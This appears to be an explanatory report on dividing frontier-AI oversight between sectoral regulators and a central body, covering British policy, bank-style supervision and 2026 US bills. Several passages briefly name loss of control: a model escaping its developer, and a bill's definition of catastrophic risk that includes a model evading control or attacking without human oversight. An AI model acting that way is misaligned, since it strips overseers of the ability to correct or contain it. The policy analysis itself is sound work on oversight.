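# Dividing oversight of frontier AI among government agencies

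## Why one AI model falls under many agencies

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. One such model may answer a bank's customers, summarise hospital notes and write software. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models. Governments oversee much of the economy through sectoral regulators, which are agencies responsible for one industry or one kind of harm, such as a bank supervisor or a medicines agency. A model used in a dozen industries therefore concerns many agencies, and the legislatures that created most of them did not anticipate such models. Dividing oversight of frontier AI means deciding which agency does what, and whether some or all of the work should go instead to a central body, a single public office responsible for general-purpose or frontier models whatever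 people use them for.

A few specialised offices already exist. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News (2026) noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the center now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and goes by CAISSI. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, describes the center's job as testing models to inform policymakers, with deeper checks for developers who volunteer. When Sexton wrote the memo in May 2026, the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models.

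Any law on frontier models has to define them, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities, an option the two state laws lack. The choice of threshold determines how much work a central body would have. Sexton cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that at least 30 models had passed the lower threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the higher one. For 2030, Epoch projects 357 models above the lower threshold and 239 above the higher. Unless someone keeps updating the threshold, an office that starts with a handful of models could end up with hundreds, many of them far behind the frontier. Sexton would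 let officials update it and would tie it to capabilities where possible.

### From developer to user

A model usually passes from its developer to another company and then to users. The developer trains the model, then either sells access over the internet or publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run a copy. The other company builds a product on the model by writing instructions, connecting its own data and perhaps giving the model tools, such as the ability to send a payment. The chain can be shorter (many people talk to the developer's own chatbot) or much longer. Below, a "use" means a product or activity in which somebody puts a model to work.

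The developer shapes what the model can do and which requests it refuses, the company deploying it decides which data and tools it can access, and the user decides what to ask. So a regulator with authority only over the bank can order the bank to switch off a faulty assistant, but it cannot order the developer to retrain the underlying model, even if the fault is in the model and affects forty other banks.

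The line between model and product is also less clear than the chain suggests. Sexton gives the example of agents, such as OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenClaw, which connect a model to software so that the model can operate a computer by itself. The model may or may not be a frontier model. He expects rules on frontier models to fail to cover these systems, which pose risks of their own.

### One model in three settings

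Suppose that a developer releases a single frontier model and three parties take it up.

A bank might turn an AI model into a customer agent that answers questions and moves money between accounts. The bank supervisor would have reason to oversee the agent, because a malfunction across thousands of accounts could threaten the bank itself. A consumer-protection agency would too, because the agent might mislead customers or treat some of them unfairly. In the United States, several bodies supervise banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. The federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress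 to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), also from September. By mid-October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). For a while, therefore, one examiner could have had a list of questions to ask about the bank's agent while another examiner's guidance excluded it.

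If a start-up turns the same model into a chatbot that gives medical advice, the agency that regulates medical devices is the natural one to oversee it. In the United States, that is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A consumer-protection agency can also act on false advertising, and a privacy regulator may have some authority over the health records. The FDA's authority depends heavily on what the maker intends the product for, so it has a far weaker claim over the developer's own chatbot, which nobody sells as a medical product. Yet a patient can type the same symptoms into that chatbot and get much the same answer, at nearly the same risk.

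The last party is an attacker who has the model search widely used software for flaws to exploit. No product or licensed firm stands between the developer and this user. Police can pursue the attacker afterwards, and a cybersecurity agency can warn the software's owners. Before the attack, the developer is the only company in the chain that an agency could ask to act. Sexton recounts that by spring 2026 the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so good at finding and fixing such flaws that the companies limited access to selected organisations, which could then patch their systems sooner. An office that tests models has its strongest claim to oversight in this case, probably along with the intelligence services. If the flaw is in a bank's payment system, the bank supervisor is involved again too.

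### The tasks that agencies can divide

A subject such as banking or medicine is only half of what a legislature hands to an agency. The other half is a task. Camacho and Glicksman (2021), in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, list nine kinds, from funding and research through standard setting and permits to inspection and enforcement, and they complain that reformers tend to forget them. For frontier AI the list comes down to roughly six:

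- setting standards, which means writing down what a developer or a product must do;
- pre-release evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities before the developer makes it available;
- permission to release, the power to decide whether the model may go out at all;
- continuing supervision of the model and its products once people use them, through inspections and reports;
- incident response, which covers finding out what went wrong and containing it;
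- enforcement, by fines, orders or court cases.

Different agencies can handle different tasks on the same subject. In American workplace safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has for decades written the standards and inspected workplaces, while a separate review commission has heard the cases against employers. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) treats this as a division that lawmakers wanted, since it separates judging from inspecting. In AI, the British AISI evaluates models, but other bodies hold any power to forbid or punish.

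An arrangement of agencies that suits one task may suit another badly. Camacho and Glicksman describe how the Obama administration, after the Ebola outbreak, put authority over biological emergencies in one directorate to gain economies of scale in tasks such as producing and distributing information, but left much of the planning spread across agencies that knew about medical treatment, epidemiology or national security. The question of who should oversee frontier AI could likewise have six answers, depending on the task, and two people who seem to disagree may have different tasks in mind.

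### Overlap, duplication, gaps and shared space

Agencies overlap when two or more of them hold authority over the same firm, product or risk. The usual American example is competition law, which both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce. Camacho and Glicksman reserve "overlap" for agencies that share both the subject and the task. By their definition, an office that tests a model does not overlap with a bank supervisor that inspects the AI agent built on it, even though both examine the same software.

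Duplication is narrower than overlap. It means two agencies do the same work on the same thing. This would happen if two offices ran the same hacking tests on the same model before the same release. Agencies with overlapping roles often don't duplicate each other's work. Freeman and Rossi point out that the Department of Justice can bring criminal cases, whereas the FTC, which is independent of the president's departments, tends to seek orders about future conduct. Those differences may or may not justify keeping both agencies, but they mean the two don't do identical work.

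A gap is a risk that no agency has both the authority and the duty to address. Gaps can remain even when many agencies regulate a field. Before the financial reforms of 2010, five federal agencies helped regulate American finance, but some financial firms that were not banks still escaped regulation.

Agencies may also be unable to do well alone even when their work doesn't overlap and every part of the problem is assigned to one of them. Freeman and Rossi coined the term shared regulatory space for this situation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, adopted the term in *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), where it covers both literal duplication and closely related responsibilities for different aspects of a larger enterprise. President Obama gave the best-known example in 2011, when he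 told Congress that the Interior Department looks after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department looks after the same fish in salt water. A frontier model that is both a bank's agent and a medical chatbot is in much the same position.

Freeman and Rossi sort these arrangements by how closely they link agencies. Some agencies share a function, as the two competition enforcers do, and some perform the same function for different products or territories. Others have different missions but must cooperate on a particular job, as park managers and border police do along the Mexican border. The closest link is concurrence, a rule that one agency cannot act unless another agrees. A power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from several agencies, any of which can stop it. If releasing a frontier model required a permit signed by several agencies, any of them could likewise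 block the release.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has its own vocabulary, and it does not quite match. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) sets out a continuum:

| GAO's term | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service |
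| Overlap | Agencies or programmes have similar goals, similar activities or similar beneficiaries |
| Duplication | Agencies or programmes carry out the same activities, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries |

GAO's *2026 Annual Report* lists the oversight of organ transplantation, which two health agencies share, as a case of fragmentation. It also reports that thirteen agencies have overlapping efforts against consumer scams, but that there is no national strategy and the agencies do not jointly collect data on how common scams are.

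GAO's terms reflect its search for waste. Its definition of fragmentation includes room for improvement, so the term implies a criticism that "shared regulatory space" does not. None of the three terms describes a risk that no agency covers. GAO accepts that it may be appropriate for several agencies to handle a large or complicated problem, so a finding of fragmentation is not by itself a case for merging them.

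### Why legislatures divide authority

Congress divides authority among agencies in other fields too. More than 99% of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 give power to agencies, according to *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, and seldom to just one. In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) found that the average law from 1947 to 2008 delegates to almost three agencies and has about two and a half clauses that give more than one body authority over the same regulatory activity. They attribute this to mistrust between the branches. When one party holds the White House and the other holds Congress, legislators split up the power to carry out a law so that they keep more control over it themselves.

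Much overlap arises because legislatures pass laws decades apart and nobody goes back to fit them together. The FTC dates from 1914, the statute behind the FDA's powers over devices from 1938, and the federal cybersecurity agency from 2018. Court rulings can add to the overlap. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a role in regulating those emissions from cars, alongside the highway safety agency's existing rules on fuel economy. Freeman and Rossi observe that the resulting system may be one no legislator would vote for, even if majorities voted for every piece of it. This account best fits AI so far. A chatbot can fall under both the FTC and the FDA because their statutes cover advertising and medical devices, though Congress never decided that both agencies should oversee it.

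A new AI statute would also involve committee politics. Members of Congress want the agencies their committees oversee to get a share of any new power, because they can then claim credit for successes and blame other committees' agencies for failures. In 2009 the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, not the EPA, certify farmers' carbon offsets under a climate bill. According to Camacho and Glicksman, congressional staff have told researchers that drafters sometimes contort statutes to protect a committee's jurisdiction.

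Compromise can also produce two agencies where one would do. Freeman and Rossi use a bargaining model from the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast to show how. The President, the House and the Senate must agree on how strict a car emissions policy should be and how far it should protect established carmakers. Each has a preferred combination and will accept only an outcome it likes better than the status quo. The EPA alone would choose a policy too strict for all three to accept, and the highway safety agency alone would choose one that favors carmakers too much. If the two agencies share authority, they have to bargain, and they will probably settle on a policy between their positions that all three lawmakers can accept. That result isn't guaranteed, and the lawmakers still have to monitor the agencies.

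Legislators may also want the expertise of more than one agency, and some oversight spreads without their involvement. *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a study of what overlapping rules cost firms, finds that individual regulators are more likely to be promoted when their agency takes on topics outside its core expertise. AI must be a tempting topic because it is so prominent. The study also finds that costs are highest when rules are inconsistent, although rules that duplicate one another are also costly.

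These divisions last because committees give up jurisdiction reluctantly, agencies defend their budgets, and the groups that benefit from an agency lobby for it. How a division arose still affects what reformers can do about it. Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to resist changing arrangements that serve its members' constituents. Where the overlap was an accident, they expect Congress to be more open to coordination through agreements between agencies or duties to consult. If overlap in AI is mostly accidental, it may be easier to rearrange now than after Congress has passed a large AI statute and its committees have claimed jurisdiction over parts of it.

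There are four main views on how to divide oversight. Some people want existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, largely under the laws they already apply. Others want one new regulator with authority over frontier models. A third group would have a central body oversee the models and sectoral regulators oversee their uses. A fourth would deliberately give several agencies overlapping authority, so that one may catch what another misses.

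## The case for relying on existing regulators

The case for leaving AI to existing regulators starts from the point that a model hurts people only once it is used in a product, such as a bank's agent that sends their money to the wrong account or a medical chatbot that tells them to ignore chest pain. The product also determines how much a mistake matters. An invented fact that would ruin a meal in a recipe app could kill someone in a hospital, so testing the model alone can't show whether either product is safe.

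If the harm from an AI system arises from how it is used, the people overseeing it need to understand that use. A medicines regulator knows what error rate doctors can tolerate in a diagnostic test, and a bank supervisor knows how a fault in one bank's payments spreads to others. Neither may know much about machine learning. The argument for relying on these agencies assumes that it is easier to add engineers to them than to teach a new AI agency about banking, medicine and every other industry. That seems plausible as long as the agencies can afford the engineers.

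Existing agencies also have legal powers and know which firms they regulate. A ban on discrimination in lending applies whether a clerk or a model rejects the applicant. A bank's supervisor can demand its records, send in examiners and, if necessary, revoke its licence. A new agency would have to wait for a statute, compete with AI companies for staff and find out which firms use AI for what. Its inspections of a bank's AI agent would then probably overlap with the bank supervisor's.

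American officials of both parties have favored relying on existing regulators. In the Lawfare essay *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) recalls the Obama administration's advice that government "should start by considering whether the existing regulations already adequately address the risk". The first Trump administration left AI to individual agencies and told them not to overregulate. Under President Biden, FTC chair Lina Khan said that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books", and commissioner Alvaro Bedoya listed some of those laws, from unfair trade practices to product liability. Khan and Bedoya were answering people who thought AI was unregulated. They had a good case that existing law applies to AI, but that does not show that existing law is enough.

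MacCarthy himself wants a new agency for social media, search, online marketplaces and similar industries, because he thinks generalist regulators and courts are ill-equipped to deal with them. But he would have even this agency treat AI as a bank supervisor would, dealing with it where it turns up in the firms it oversees. It could act against pricing algorithms that collude in an online marketplace, or make a social media company assess the danger of AI-generated content on its service. It would not regulate AI as such, or the providers of general-purpose models. MacCarthy leaves open whether another agency should do that, so his essay is compatible with a central body for models.

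### How the British arrangement works

Britain has gone furthest in making this preference an explicit policy. In 2022 DCMS, then the digital ministry, proposed common, non-statutory principles for AI and said it would try to "work with existing processes rather than create new ones". The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, took the same approach. According to Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation*, ministers blamed a "patchwork of legal regimes" for holding firms back but ruled out a new central regulator. They hoped common principles would make the existing regimes more consistent.

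The Commons science committee's *Governance of AI* (2024) lists the five principles. AI systems should be safe and secure, they should be open enough for people to understand how they reach their results, and they should treat people fairly. Somebody should also be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI white paper* (2023), each regulator should apply the principles to the uses of AI within its remit, issue guidance on how to comply, and work with other regulators to help businesses. If a lender scores applicants with a model, for example, the financial regulator might interpret fairness through its rules on the treatment of customers, and the data protection regulator through the law on personal data.

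No statute requires regulators to do any of this. In 2024 the government decided not to impose a legal duty yet and to keep the question under review, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*.

UK ministers foresaw that some risks would fall between regulators, so they proposed a central government function to monitor the whole system without regulating firms itself. In its 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government said it had set up this function and was recruiting a team to assess and monitor risks across sectors. The team can identify gaps, but a regulator with suitable powers, or Parliament, has to fill them.

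The regulators also coordinate among themselves, mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum dates from July 2020 and links the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct. Its joint teams share knowledge and develop collective views on subjects such as algorithmic processing, according to Computer Weekly. In 2024 the forum opened a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, where firms could get one informal answer to a question that concerned several of the four regulators.

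The forum cannot overrule its members. The medicines regulator and the Bank of England's supervisory arm do not belong to it, so a start-up with a medical chatbot gets only part of its answer there. In an early report, covered in the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast-changing sector*, a House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step" and worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between regulators as their workload grew.

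Regulators themselves support relying on existing agencies. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) records the evidence that officials from the communications regulator Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the equality commission gave to a parliamentary inquiry on 4 February 2026. Computer Weekly reported that regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator", arguing that sector regulators are best placed to handle a general-purpose technology. Their experience gives this view some weight, though agencies are rarely willing to give up jurisdiction.

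Funding is a more obvious weakness. The government set aside £10 million to prepare regulators for AI, which the Commons science committee called "clearly insufficient" compared with even the UK revenues of leading AI developers, according to WiredGov. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that two years later, several regulators told MPs they lacked resources more than statutory powers. Their testimony supports the claim that existing agencies have the legal powers they need for many uses of AI, but weakens the claim that they can start work sooner than a new agency could.

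Some uses of AI have no regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told a UK Parliament committee in October 2025 that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He named recruitment, employment and large parts of the public sector, such as benefits administration, as areas without a regulator. The argument that existing regulators know their sectors does not apply in these areas, because no agency has built up that knowledge. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, more than two years after the government announced a central function for roughly that purpose. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

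### Why a supervisor's guidance can bind

Other jurisdictions also address AI sector by sector, as Britain does. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models and systems, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous ones, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant instruments, of which 25 govern a single sector. Those 25 come from ten jurisdictions and contain 97 of the 382 provisions found.

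Financial services account for the largest share of provisions, with 21 in five documents, none of which is a statute. Schwab and colleagues still classify 15 of the 21 as enforceable soft law, over a quarter of all provisions in that class. They attribute this to the relationship between regulator and firm. A bank is already on its supervisor's register and talks to it regularly, so it can expect questions at the next supervisory meeting if it disregards a guidance note on AI. An expert who reviewed the findings for the United Arab Emirates said that a licensed institution there risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance.

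The best practical argument for using existing regulators is probably that they can issue guidance without waiting for a legislature, and the firms they supervise have reason to follow it from the day it appears. British financial authorities took this route in 2026 with a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. South Korea's general AI statute creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, but the country's financial guidelines do, and they call for immediate reports from firms if an AI incident might grow into a systemic risk.

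Financial guidance scores well almost by definition, however, because Schwab and colleagues class a recommendation as enforceable when the body that issued it has enforcement powers. They studied what documents require, not whether firms comply. Their evidence on behaviour comes from interviews and expert reviews in a few countries. One interviewee described how Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. The mechanism is plausible and fits what people who deal with bank supervisors would expect, but nobody has yet measured how strong it is for AI.

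The same relationship limits what the guidance can cover. Duties to report fraud or data breaches apply only when those events occur. Schwab and colleagues point out that a serious model failure may involve no breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, in which case there may be no duty to report it.

### Reaching the developer through its customers

The main objection is that no sectoral regulator has authority over a developer that sells to every sector. The mapping supports this. Of the 97 sectoral provisions, 25 apply to providers and only four concern the evaluation of the model itself. Those four, three in Singapore and one in Britain, are not enforceable. Britain's twelve binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, place no duty on providers of general-purpose models.

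The objection needs one correction, because regulators responsible for a kind of harm rather than an industry can sometimes act on a developer directly. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country and set conditions for its return, which OpenAI addressed within weeks. MacCarthy cites the case as a sign of how powerful privacy law can be. But privacy law gave the authority power over OpenAI's handling of personal data, which is little help with a model that finds flaws in other people's software.

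Defenders of the sectoral approach reply that regulators can influence AI developers through the companies they already supervise. If a supervisor holds a bank responsible for whatever its AI agent does, the bank will want test results, audit rights and a promise of compensation from its supplier, and the supplier will want the same from the developer. If enough banks ask, the developer may find it cheaper to fix the model than to lose the banks' business. Liability works similarly, since a hospital that pays damages for a faulty chatbot has reason to recover the money from whoever caused the fault.

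Parts of this chain already exist. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, so vendors who sell there need tools that can pass. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of its licensees' AI suppliers every year. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires tests before release and again after a major update to the model, though only from companies that sell to the state.

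How much pressure reaches the developer depends first on the deployer's bargaining power. A large bank or a national government can insist on terms, while a small clinic usually accepts the standard contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers in Britain were far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk. Such contracts push responsibility down to the deployer, but the reply depends on pressure moving up to the developer. The committee wants due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. Such legislation could greatly strengthen the upstream pressure, but it would also be a direct rule on developers, which the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

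A developer may also respond by producing documents instead of improving its model. Schwab and colleagues relate an argument that, under EU rules, a provider can keep the trained model identical everywhere and give European customers fuller paperwork, because the paperwork is cheap compared with the model. The same could easily happen if forty banks each sent a developer a questionnaire.

Buyers ask for protection against harms that would affect them. A bank cares whether its agent misleads depositors, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model would help a stranger attack a water company or make a pathogen. Attackers who use the model directly will not ask for those tests either. When a developer publishes the weights, many users never sign a negotiated contract, and nobody can recall the copies.

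The reply works reasonably well for harms to a firm's own customers in industries with a strong supervisor and large buyers, but it achieves very little for dangerous capabilities that outsiders can misuse. That is a serious limit for frontier models, since those capabilities are a large part of the reason for singling them out.

### British frontier legislation in late 2026

Britain has partly conceded the point by setting up AISI, which tests frontier models alongside the sectoral system, with the developers' consent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement in July in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He argued that Britain had gained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI through technical skill, and that any new method would have to produce a better result.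 He did not rule out giving this access a statutory basis. When an MP remarked that Britain could not stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models", and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Pressure for legislation grew during the autumn, but in October Narayan told his party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). That same month, however, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026) describes the clause as a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such a power would apply to developers regardless of which sector they sold to. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and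 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a release.

Ministers have since prioritised an international agreement, which they plan to seek through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, before any dedicated law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2 December 2026). Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, saying that rules made by Britain alone could restrict access to technology from abroad (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He spoke after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI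 law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

In the 2023 white paper, ministers argued that the regulators closest to each use of AI would oversee it best. Reynolds worries instead that developers will withhold their models from a country that makes demands on them. Developers could do that just as easily if the demands came from a medicines regulator or a bank supervisor, so his argument supports lighter rules but has little bearing on which agency should apply them.

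## The case for one regulator of frontier models

Supporters of a single regulator for frontier models worry first about harms to people other than a developer's customers, which those customers have little reason to prevent. They also worry about dangers that exist before anyone has built a product. For instance, a model that escapes its developer's control may do damage even if it has no customers.

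The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made an early version of the argument in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024). It was responding to companies such as Nvidia and IBM, which wanted each industry's regulator to handle AI in its own field. The group accepted that this had made sense when nearly every AI system did one narrow job. But it argued that people could misuse general-purpose models in many fields at once, that the models were improving very fast, and that they might slip out of control. It wanted a central regulator whose requirements would get stricter as a model's capabilities grew.

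In its July version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased lending and bad medical advice, so the regulator would have a narrow subject that no sectoral regulator already covers.

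To prevent a frontier model from causing serious harm, a regulator has to see it early. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months before release, perhaps to help build the next one. Banks and hospitals have not yet bought the model at that stage, so their regulators have no reason to ask about it. The regulator also needs people who can test models, and if ten agencies each tried to hire them, they would bid against one another as well as against the developers. Each extra agency that holds unreleased weights, or results from tests of whether a model can help build weapons, also increases the risk of a leak.

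Frontier developers are few enough to oversee directly. The July bill reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the targets as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

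These arguments are stronger for some tasks than for others. The shortage of testers and the danger of leaks are good reasons to have one body run pre-release evaluations, but they have little bearing on who should take a developer to court afterwards.

### Supervision on the model of banking

A more ambitious argument is that one regulator should handle several tasks. Wills proposes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that governments oversee developers much as they oversee banks. Under supervision, as he defines it, officials can obtain private information without opening a formal investigation and have discretion over how to respond. They could read a developer's risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. If something worried them, they could start with informal advice, then require changes, delay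 a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

The law would ban training a model above some threshold of computing power without submitting to supervision. The supervisor would start with regular reports on safety measures and test results and ask for more information where needed. It would also learn what unannounced capabilities a developer had discovered and how the developer was using its own models. Wills thinks supervisors could stagger releases too, so that critical institutions had time to prepare for a new capability before everyone got it.

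He prefers this to detailed rules because nobody yet knows which rules would work. A rule about a particular test may be obsolete within a year, whereas a supervisor can change what it asks for. But giving officials discretion is risky, and his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow it only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

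If Wills is right, separating the people who examine models from the people who can act on the results has a drawback. A developer that disagrees with the findings of Britain's AISI, for example, may release the model anyway. Under Wills's scheme, the developer would have a reason to be forthcoming because it would know that the examiner could delay the launch.

A regulator with information and power can still fail if its officials hesitate to use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that Fed supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. This is a warning about modeling AI oversight on bank supervision, though it doesn't show that a supervisor with less information would have done better.

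### The aviation comparison

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the power to block releases, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI published plans in the same five weeks. All three men want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. The head of Google DeepMind would rely on an industry-funded body, and the head of OpenAI on an international forum.

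An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and the FAA can ground a fleet later. Both powers carry over easily to AI. A regulator could block a model's release or order the developer to withdraw it, though a withdrawal order is of little use once the weights are public. One agency should examine the model however many companies will use it, just as the FAA certifies an airliner's design instead of leaving each airline's home state to certify it separately.

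The comparison with the FAA is weaker in other respects. The FAA tests designs against detailed standards that draw on decades of accident investigations. Nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control of AI, and a new model may arrive before investigators have understood the last one. The FAA also oversees airlines, pilots and maintenance. It can regulate both the design and the use of aircraft because flying is one industry, whereas an AI agency with the same reach would have to supervise hospitals, banks and software firms. The comparison therefore supports having a single agency decide on release, but not having it oversee everything that happens afterwards.

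### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three substantial proposals for such a regulator. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the third, a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

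The July and December versions of FRONTIER differ. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the July bill, H.R. 9925, and Trahan cosponsored it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one of these auditors. A developer would not need permission to release a model, but an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

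The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

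Trahan's revised bill keeps the private auditors and a power to block models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The table compares both versions with the other two proposals. It uses the sponsors' summary for the July bill and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues for the rest.

| | FRONTIER, July (H.R. 9925) | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
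|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the regulator | Commerce, under a new Under Secretary | Commerce | Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Commerce |
| Who checks models | Private auditors with a federal licence | Private auditors | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private auditors |
| Does release need approval? | No | No licensing regime | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes |
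| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The federal government | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government, by refusing approval or blocking a dangerous model |
| State law | Bars new state duties on developers in the areas it covers | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

The SAFE draft gives the government the most to do. Government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. However, they see a practical weakness in the timing, because the emergency powers would start almost at once but most other measures would take 18 months. Existing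 regulators can issue guidance much sooner.

In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas. He wanted a law requiring them at every company. Under the MONITOR Act, private organisations check the models, and the government decides whether they can be released.

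The sponsors' attitude to state law has changed quickly. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a statutory basis and could have overridden three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE outline "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

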